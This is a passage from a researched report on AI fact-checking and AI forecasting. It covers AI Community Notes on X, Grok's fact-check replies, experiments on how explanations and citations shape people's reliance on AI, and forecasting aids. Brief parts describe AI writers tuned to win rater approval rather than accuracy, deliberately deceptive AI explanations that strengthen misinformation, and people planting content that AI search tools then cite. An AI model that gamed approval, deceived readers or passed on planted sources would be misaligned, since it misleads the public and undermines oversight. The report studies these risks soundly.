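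AI looks much better in a broader comparison, but the choice of posts could explain most of its apparent lead over people. The R Street Institute examined all notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X showed 18.0% of the notes by AI writers and 8.9% of those by people. Many human notes warn of cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers rarely cover, and the AI writers get posts that users have already flagged. In Li and Bakker's study, where people and AI wrote about the same posts, human notes succeeded 18% of the time.

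### How much AI writers have added

Miller and colleagues report the platform-wide effects in a September 2026 paper. All six work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, and they built the largest AI writer, so they are assessing their own product, though the ratings and code are public. Li and Bakker are more independent, but they also evaluated their own system and thank three of X's staff for discussions.

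The number of helpful notes per day, counting human and AI writers together, rose by 86.0% between the start of September 2025, just before X admitted the first AI writer, and 20 September 2026. AI seems to have caused all of this growth, though a before-and-after comparison can't show that it did. The company's system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of helpful notes in June 2026. For every 100 helpful notes a day before the change, there were 186 in September 2026. If the Community Writer still had its June share, it wrote 97 of those and everyone else wrote 89. Those 89 include notes by other AI writers, so people were probably producing somewhat fewer helpful notes than before.

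Of the posts that had a helpful note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that volunteers saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean those posts would otherwise have gone without a note. On posts where the Community Writer and somebody else both wrote notes, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, so it may have kept some volunteers from writing notes of their own. Even in those cases, readers gain if the note appears sooner.

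People willing to rate notes are now the scarce resource. The Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes in June, but its notes received only 22% of the ratings, partly because it withdraws notes that get poor early ratings. A simple statistical model checks the incoming ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three.

### Does the training teach accuracy or acceptability?

In this arrangement, AI systems propose notes, and people who usually disagree with each other decide which ones the public sees. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written partly by X staff, argued for this approach before the first AI writers went live. It also proposed using people's ratings of the notes to train the AI systems.

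Raters do stop mistakes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that, in discussing an incident in September 2025, said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. Raters kept it from appearing. But a draft can mislead people without being approved. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note that falsely claimed an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The note was never published, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which he later deleted.

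The vote is a weaker safeguard if developers train their systems to pass it. The Community Writer uses two models, one of them trained on notes that people had rated helpful. Each model drafts up to three notes, and X's classifier picks the most promising one from each. More filters then discard notes that seem unlikely to reach helpful status. Hackenburg and colleagues made chatbots more persuasive in much the same way, but their software predicted whether people would change their minds. Approval from people on both sides is a much better target than persuasion, but a false note can still pass if both sides find it credible.

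There is some evidence that the two targets overlap. Raters were more likely to credit Li and Bakker's AI notes with good sources than human notes (58% against 51%), and an independent rating of the cited websites supported this. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), which introduced a dataset of posts and notes, found that predicting a note's helpfulness also helps to predict whether there is enough evidence to judge a claim. The Community Writer also has one filter that checks facts by comparing images in a post with screenshots of the cited pages.

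Neither field study measured accuracy, though. Both measured ratings, and neither had professional fact-checkers assess a sample of the notes. The closest measure is a tag that raters can add when they find fault with a note. Raters tagged the note as incorrect in 24% of critical ratings of AI notes and 23% of those of human notes, although the AI notes had fewer critics. The finding in the previous section that 97% of notes about COVID-19 were accurate comes from notes written before AI writers existed. Helpfulness may have been a good sign of accuracy when volunteers were trying to write good notes, but a worse one once software selects for it. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the published studies couldn't have detected it.

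Before writing anything, the Community Writer predicts whether a post will end up with a helpful note, and it drops 83% of the posts in X's largest feed. The dropped posts include about a quarter of those in the feed on which people wrote a helpful note. A system built this way will also tend to avoid false claims that one side is determined to believe, since no correction would win agreement from both sides. X's rules push all AI developers in this direction by letting an AI writer publish 50 notes a day at a net success rate of 10% and 500 at 20%. Li and colleagues warned that chasing predicted scores could also make the notes bland.

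More human involvement in the writing might help. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises using volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Ratings improved most after Grok adopted a suggestion that challenged the main claim of its draft, so raters seem to reward corrections of substance as well as tone. But Collaborative Notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by AI or people alone, largely because too few people took part.

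### Grok answers without a vote

Anyone on X can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer that no rater has approved. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted around 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

*Fact-check?* examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026 and found that only 3.3% displayed a Community Note. Grok typically answered within a minute. Notes take much longer, but they appear under the post for everyone to see, whereas a typical Grok reply reaches few people besides the person who asked. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that the median reply had 44 views in a sample of 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025.

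Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes can't do. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes to say that posts in the 2026 sample were accurate, but X's rules don't allow it to display such notes. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it called the post true about half the time. If those verdicts are right, they can improve discernment by raising belief in true claims.

It is uncertain whether AI-written fact-checks are right. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A later version of the same research, cited in *Fact-check?*, used 188 posts and found 57.9% and 59.3%. These similar figures don't show that Grok is as accurate as the professionals, because agreement with them is a poor measure of accuracy when they disagree with one another so often. Comparing the two bots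 gives a firmer lower limit on errors. Renault and colleagues found that on 13.6% of the posts that both bots rated, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. At least one bot must have been wrong each time, unless the claim was too vague to have an answer.

Breaking news is especially difficult. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's problems during a conflict in which fake footage of strikes spread quickly. Chatbots may do better on false stories that someone has had time to debunk. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and the company NewsGuard asked chatbots 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. According to the headline, the chatbots did "surprisingly well".

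Grok also gives readers little help in checking its answers. In the 2026 sample, 30.4% of answers named a source or included a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. By contrast, the R Street Institute found at least one link in every AI-written Community Note. The same technology produces both, so the difference comes from the rules that X applies to notes.

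Grok may even weaken Community Notes, the system that checks other AI writers. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that in the first three months after Grok launched on X, Community Notes had fewer requests, contributors, notes and ratings than the earlier trend predicted. Something else may have caused the shortfall, but if people who get an instant answer from Grok stop rating notes, fewer people will be left to judge the AI-written ones.

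### Effects on readers

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, in which people judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks by humans did help. ChatGPT's didn't, partly because people believed true headlines less when it wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain. The researchers first posted the study in 2023, so the model they tested is now several generations old.

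Later studies are more encouraging. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people and found that fact-checks improved discernment even when readers thought AI had helped produce them. An AI label doesn't seem to make a good fact-check less effective, so the earlier failure is more likely explained by the poor verdicts.

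Renault and colleagues tested AI fact-checks on 1,592 Americans and found they made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. However, Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, which didn't happen with Perplexity. People on X always know when they are reading Grok, and those who ask it for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, so its corrections may work least well on the people who distrust it.

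For most people, the alternative to asking a chatbot is searching the web. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, using randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Conversations with AI raised belief in true political statements and lowered belief in false ones about as much as searching did. This held across several issues, models and sets of instructions. The result counts against the fear that people who switch from search engines to chatbots will end up misinformed.

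All of these experiments measured beliefs about claims that the AI had just discussed or checked. A month-long study led by Anku Rani and Valdemar Danry at the MIT Media Lab also tested people on new items without the AI's help. Participants judged news more accurately while the AI helped them, but by the fourth week they were worse at judging unfamiliar items on their own than they had been at the start. The study was small, and people who always have a fact-checker available may not mind this decline, though they would rely more on whoever runs it.

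## Do citations and explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong?

People who rely on an AI fact-checker need a way to tell when it is wrong. Developers usually offer explanations, which give reasons for an answer, and citations, which link to pages that should support it.

Researchers call it appropriate reliance when people accept an AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. An experiment has to measure both, because an aid that makes people accept everything can raise their scores when the AI is usually right. For example, if an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, people who accept every answer will get 80 right without catching any of its 20 errors.

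| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 56 (70%) | 10 (50%) | 66 |
| Answer with explanation | 72 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 78 |

The explanation raises the final score by 12, but people catch only six of the AI's mistakes instead of ten. They accept both right and wrong answers 20 percentage points more often, so they are no better at telling them apart. The score rises only because people follow the AI more often and it is usually right. If the AI had answered only 40 of the 100 questions correctly, the same explanation would have lowered the score from 58 to 54.

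### Explanations make wrong answers more convincing too

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people judge reviews or answer logic questions with an AI's help. They picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that following it blindly would not improve accuracy. People working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. But adding explanations helped no more than just showing how confident the AI was, because explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

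*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations by ChatGPT. Eighty people, in five groups, checked claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. ChatGPT's verdict was right 78% of the time. People who read its explanations judged 87% of claims correctly when ChatGPT was right but only 35% when it was wrong, compared with 49% for people who saw only the claim. People who read Wikipedia passages instead judged 79% correctly when ChatGPT was right and 54% when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was almost the same (74% with explanations, 73% with passages), but people took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages.

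A larger experiment found the same trade-off with a newer model. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. Participants could consult the full article, three passages picked by a keyword search, or an explanation from a language model. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's averages.

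| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83% | 84% | 19% |
| Explanation | 25 | 81% | 98% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people given explanations missed more than twice as many errors as people given the article. The researchers had told the explanation group that a different AI would check each answer, but had instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected anyway. A dishonest fact-checker could similarly defend answers while claiming to check them.

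Longer reasoning may not help people notice wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people maths and science exam problems that were mostly too hard for them, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. An explanation defending the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74%, and of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. Showing the model's full written reasoning raised acceptance of right answers to 75% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%. This is a better result than readers might expect from the paper's warnings about such reasoning. But each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points mean little.

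The same experiment showed that people are poor judges of whether the reasoning has helped them. When participants said the model's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and were correct 67% of the time.

These experiments mostly concern mistakes, but *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) tested deliberately deceptive explanations and found that they could strengthen belief in misinformation. This fits Costello and colleagues' finding that people rated a misleading chatbot's arguments above an honest one's.

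### Citations raise trust even when nobody opens them

A link, unlike an explanation, can lead to information that contradicts the AI. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from an AI that was wrong half the time.

| What came with the AI's answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
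|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Three sources | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

When the AI was wrong, sources alone helped people the most, and adding an explanation removed most of that benefit. Accuracy was low throughout, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

If these rates held for any AI, sources without an explanation would give the best average score only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that accuracy, including an explanation would raise the average score even though people would catch fewer mistakes. The developer of an accurate system therefore has a good reason to include one, and would not see the harm by looking at average scores.

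Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. This protection will weaken if models get better at writing consistent explanations for wrong answers.

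The sources in that experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but bad citations can also raise trust. In Li and Aral (2025), *Human Trust in AI Search*, a representative sample of 4,927 Americans read AI search results on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. References made people trust the results more, and it made no difference whether the links were valid.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Some answers had citations taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with relevant citations most, but they also trusted answers with random citations more than answers with none. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations did not raise trust among people who checked them. Their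 average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be chance.

Few people checked the sources. Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address, which happened for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened at least one source for 26% of the answers that offered them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Opening a source may not have caused this difference, since more careful participants may have been more likely to open one.

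### How often cited pages support the answer

Citation quality varies widely between systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives results for systems that search many web pages and write a report. On one set of 100 research tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On another 100 tasks, drawn from real use of the search engine Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two tests score citations differently, and newer models may do better.

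Even if 94% of citations are accurate, many reports will contain a bad one. If errors are independent, a report with ten cited claims has a 54% chance of having no bad citations. At 78% accuracy, the chance is 8%.

According to *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), an AI's citation can link to a working page on the right topic that does not support the AI's claim. A reader who only glances at the page may miss the error. To find it, the reader has to locate the relevant passage and compare it with the AI's sentence, which takes much longer than checking that the page exists.

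### Checking has to be easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide only if it lets them verify the answer easily. Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, you have to solve the maze yourself or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws the path, you can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, if an AI calls a review positive and highlights the words that influenced its verdict, you still have to read the review to know whether the verdict is right.

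Fok and Weld applied this idea to 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation made verification possible, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they may not have needed the explanation. This strongly supports the theory, though Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

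Let *c* be the time it takes to check an answer, *s* the time it takes to solve the problem yourself, and *p* the share of answers the AI gets right. If you check every answer, the check catches every mistake, and you solve the problem yourself whenever an answer fails, each problem takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*s* on average. That is faster than working alone only if *c* is less than *ps*. For a ten-minute problem and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the check has to take less than eight minutes.

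But most people are choosing between checking the answer and simply accepting it. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites experiments in which search tools built on language models halved the time people spent on a task, and careful checking would use up much of the time saved. Si and colleagues found that checking took two and a half minutes per claim. At that rate, a person would reach a mistake about every 11 minutes if the AI is wrong 22% of the time, but only about every two hours if it is wrong 2% of the time. As AI gets more accurate, people have less reason to check it, so the remaining mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed.

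Explanations can work well when readers have everything they need to check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, which can be answered from their text alone. Explanations by a language model raised agreement with correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong answers that people overcame from 27.5% to 47.5%. Bansal and colleagues had found no such benefit on LSAT questions, perhaps because their explanations were harder to follow. Political claims differ from LSAT questions because the facts that would expose a bad argument are usually not in the text.

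### What the remedies cost

Putting the evidence in front of readers makes checking easier. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight claims or do more research. Participants could open two evidence documents for each claim with buttons in the same window, and 64% opened both every time. People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Explanations made no clear difference to either figure, so they may be less harmful when the evidence is easy to reach. But they did reduce reading. A little over half of the participants given explanations opened every document, compared with 83% of those without them.

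Those conditions were favourable, because the researchers had asked participants to assess the AI and told them that the evidence was reasonably reliable. But in Irons and colleagues' experiment, short passages also led people to reject more right answers than the full article did, possibly because three paragraphs were sometimes too few to confirm a complicated answer.

Another remedy is to have the AI argue both for and against its answer. In a 2023 experiment by Si and colleagues, this raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. Palod and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Compared with people who saw a one-sided explanation, those who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers (47% instead of 58%) but also fewer right ones (68% instead of 74%). Part of the benefit in Si and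 colleagues' experiment arose because ChatGPT sometimes failed to defend the wrong side, so both arguments reached the same conclusion and readers could infer the answer. Readers may not get this clue from newer models that can argue any side fluently.

Stating uncertainty reduces people's trust, but not always in the claims that deserve less of it. When Li and Aral coloured parts of the AI's text to show how confident it was, people trusted the results less, even when the colours marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people used 63% of the verdicts that came with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. This didn't help them, because the researchers had made high certainty equally common for right and wrong verdicts. A confidence score is useful only if the AI is right more often when the score is high.

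Developers can also ask users to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research in which prompts to deliberate made people accept fewer wrong answers but like the systems less. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), withholding the direct answer has a similar effect, but it often takes longer and doesn't reliably help people judge when to rely on the AI. A company that tunes its product on user ratings would probably drop both features.

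### Can these features protect people from manipulation?

Sources and passages helped in these experiments because the researchers supplied honest ones, which could contradict the AI when it was wrong. A manipulator would choose evidence that supported the false answer, or true statements that mislead by omission.

A manipulator does not need to control the AI. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers published content on platforms that AI search tools often cite, and the content appeared in the tools' citations and answers. Many of these platforms let anyone with an ordinary account post. A user who looks further to check an answer may find the same planted page. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot. Participants often checked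 its answers against the same sources it had used. They also found answers with citations more trustworthy without feeling any need to check them.

As most products present them, explanations and citations do more to make answers convincing than to reduce manipulation. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study also found the more convincing, one-sided explanations helpful more often than two-sided ones (83% versus 72% of the time). Evidence placed beside the answer does help people catch honest mistakes, but it could protect them from a dishonest operator only if it were selected independently of that operator, for example by a browser that ran its own search. In Irons and colleagues' study, the passages that best exposed errors came from an ordinary keyword search, so finding such evidence does not require a model that can persuade.

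## Can forecasting aids and argument maps inform people without arguing for a side?

A fact-checker has to reach a verdict, so its explanations take a side. A forecasting aid can give an event a 30% chance without arguing that it will or won't happen, and an argument map can show the reasons for and against a position without recommending one. But in practice, forecasting systems usually give reasons with their numbers, and someone has to choose which arguments a map includes.

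### Why the Brier score rewards honest forecasts

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

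Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. Their expected score depends on the number they report:

| Reported chance | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

In general, someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first part reflects how uncertain the event is, and they can't change it. The second part is a penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if they report what they believe. Squaring is essential because, if the score were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, this forecaster could improve their expected score from 0.42 to 0.30 by reporting 100% instead of an honest 70%.

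Developers can train a model on the same score. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a fairly small language model answered questions about events with probabilities, and its reward was the negative Brier score. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses this reward with live questions, whose answers nobody knows when the model forecasts.

When a forecasting model is trained on outcomes, its reward doesn't depend on whether readers are convinced, so a persuasive argument for a wrong forecast doesn't raise its score. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, by contrast, picked the replies most likely to change someone's mind. Forecasting training does start from a general model that can already persuade, but it doesn't directly reward the model for becoming more persuasive.

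The exception is forecasts that affect the events they predict. If enough people believe a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system whose live forecasts reached a large audience could therefore improve its score by being convincing. Developers can avoid this by training on forecasts that nobody sees.

According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), training on outcomes has improved Brier scores by 5 to 10%, but models trained for too long may start giving forecasts close to 0% or 100%. Stopping the training early helps prevent this.

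### How AI forecasters work, and how good they are

One of the strongest AI forecasters comes from the company Cassi. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it works roughly like this:

1. The system breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. It retrieves up-to-date material and discards whatever is irrelevant or too old.
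3. Several models each make a forecast.
4. Another language model analyses their reasoning and produces the final number.

Simpler systems average the forecasts, which works best when the forecasters make different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the squared error by about *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. Averaging these three models therefore removes about 15% of the squared error, and averaging a hundred similar models would remove at most 23%.

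Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which would make averaging far more useful. But that range comes from other research, and on yes-or-no questions everyone's errors tend to go in the same direction. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast is too low. The models may therefore be less unusual than the comparison suggests.

Mixing models still seems worthwhile. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different models became more accurate after reviewing one another's forecasts, while copies of the same model did not.

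AI forecasters now perform about as well as the best people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. A simpler bot that combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search came 33rd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, so much of the skill may lie in the system around the model. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer contest still under way, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places.

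A separate Metaculus series compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals took the top four places on the summer leaderboard. Choosing good bots matters, since a team of all 274 lost by 12.08 points.

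In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on its test, ForecastBench. It acknowledged that the comparison relied on extrapolation, because the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI has caught up with them. Its *Not So Fast* objects that AI forecasters rely on prediction market prices, so their forecasts change whenever the market moves.

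*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that when a benchmark compares an AI's forecasts with those of a human crowd, the AI can match the crowd by looking up its forecast and copying it, without adding anything. Someone who only wants a good estimate may not mind. But if traders start relying on AI systems that rely on the market, the market price will contain less independent information.

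### What happens when people forecast with AI

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large experiment on giving people forecasting help from a language model. In November 2023, 991 people predicted six quantities, such as the dollar's value in roubles at the end of the year. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo that followed the practices of superforecasters. Others had a deliberately poor version, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. A control group had a weaker chatbot that was told not to make forecasts. When the two GPT-4 Turbo versions made forecasts on their own, the poor one overestimated the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

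The table shows errors relative to the spread of the control group's errors. Lower numbers are better.

| Assistant | Average person's error | Same, without the Bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast | Same, without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chatbot, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Good forecasting assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Poor forecasting assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

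Across all six questions, the poor assistant reduced people's errors by 28% and the good one by 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison was heavily affected by one question, which asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. The poor assistant's users gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant was clearly better.

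The last column is more worrying. Without the Bitcoin question, people with the poor assistant were individually more accurate than the control group, but their median forecast was almost twice as far from the truth. This can happen if an assistant prevents wild guesses but pushes everyone in the same direction, so that their errors no longer cancel out. Schoenegger and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the data. On all six questions, the poor assistant's group had the best median, so it is plausible but not established that such an assistant makes group forecasts worse.

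It is also unclear why a bad adviser helped. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking through numbers and uncertainty made people think harder. Everyone in the experiment had some kind of chatbot, so the results don't show how people would have done without one.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) did include people without AI. Participants in Berkeley, California forecast real events from the prediction market Polymarket. They discussed the questions in teams of three, but each made their own forecast. Ming then sorted those who had AI by how they used it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

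| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

People who used AI to check their own guesses scored worse than the 25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. Ming's notes suggest that the AI reinforced their reasoning instead of challenging it. If so, the AI misled them by helping them argue for their own side, even though it had no side itself. However, two of the groups had only nine people each, and nobody was randomly assigned to a way of using the AI. The people who reasoned with it were also more curious and intellectually humble, and might have done well anyway.

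Most participants would have done better by copying the AI's number exactly. This favours tools that report a forecast, at least when the AI is more accurate than its users. Ming also tried a model that asked questions and never gave answers. It stopped people from copying, but those who would have copied did no better than people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction 1 or 2 out of 10.

AI forecasts do not yet seem to have swayed experienced forecasters much. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The community's forecasts moved towards what language models would have suggested, but no more than their general movement towards the truth could explain. The test was too weak to rule out a small influence, and Metaculus users are probably harder to sway than most people.

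### Do the reasons add accuracy or only confidence?

The assistants in these experiments could give both numbers and reasons, so we can't tell from the results how much the reasons contributed. Another part of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* separated the two, though not for forecasting. People answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. The explanation slightly raised their average confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81, but not their accuracy, which was 49.8% before they saw it and 48.8% after.

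Reasons may be more useful if readers can examine and remove them one at a time. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) argues that AI forecasters often gather plenty of evidence but then just tell a story about it. It proposes a report that starts from a base probability and adjusts it one factor at a time. Suppose a central bank has cut interest rates at one in five meetings under similar conditions, which gives odds of 1 to 4. If weak employment figures double the odds, the forecast rises to 1 to 2, or 33%. A reader who thinks the bank already knew about the weak employment can remove that step and return to 20%.

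A report like this can still leave out a factor that points the other way. The Brier score depends only on the final number, so training on it doesn't test whether the listed factors produced the forecast.

Scoring can hold forecasters accountable only once outcomes are known. A forecast about 2040 can't be scored for well over a decade, and many policy forecasts can never be scored. For example, a forecast of unemployment under a new tax becomes void if the government drops the tax. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows one way to handle this. It publishes forecasts and reasoning from three AI companies beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and keeps annulled questions visible so that the record is complete. Readers can see where forecasters disagree, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if the AI systems share the same errors.

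In a Forethought essay, Lukas Finnveden suggests training capable models only on old data, which would let developers test long-range forecasts against events that have since happened. Simple logic can also catch some errors, such as rating an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2040. Neither method can show that a particular forecast for 2040 is right. Readers have to judge such a forecast by its reasons and the system's record on shorter-term questions, so a persuasive rationale can do the most harm when the forecast is long-range.

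### How an argument map reaches a conclusion

To turn a text into an argument map, a person or a program picks out the claims and decides which ones support or attack each other. Suppose a debate about a town's high street contains these four claims:

- A: The council should close the high street to cars.
- B: Shops would lose customers. (attacks A)
- C: Shops on two nearby streets gained customers when those streets closed to cars. (attacks B)
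- D: Those shops gained customers because a railway station opened next to them. (attacks C)

A standard rule called grounded semantics determines which claims to accept. It accepts every claim that nothing attacks and rejects every claim that an accepted one attacks. It then repeats these steps, ignoring attacks from rejected claims, until nothing changes. Here it accepts D because nothing attacks it, and therefore rejects C. With C rejected, it accepts B and rejects A, so the case for closing the street fails.

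Without D, C would survive and eliminate B, so A would survive too. Suppose someone then adds claim E, that the station opened a year after the shops gained customers. The two sides dispute the date, so D and E attack each other. Every claim now has an attacker, so the rule leaves all five undecided.

Neither the eloquence nor the strength of an argument directly affects the result under this rule, so a weak objection with no reply eliminates a claim just as a strong one does. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses a graded rule instead. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores the strength of each from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then calculates the verdict.

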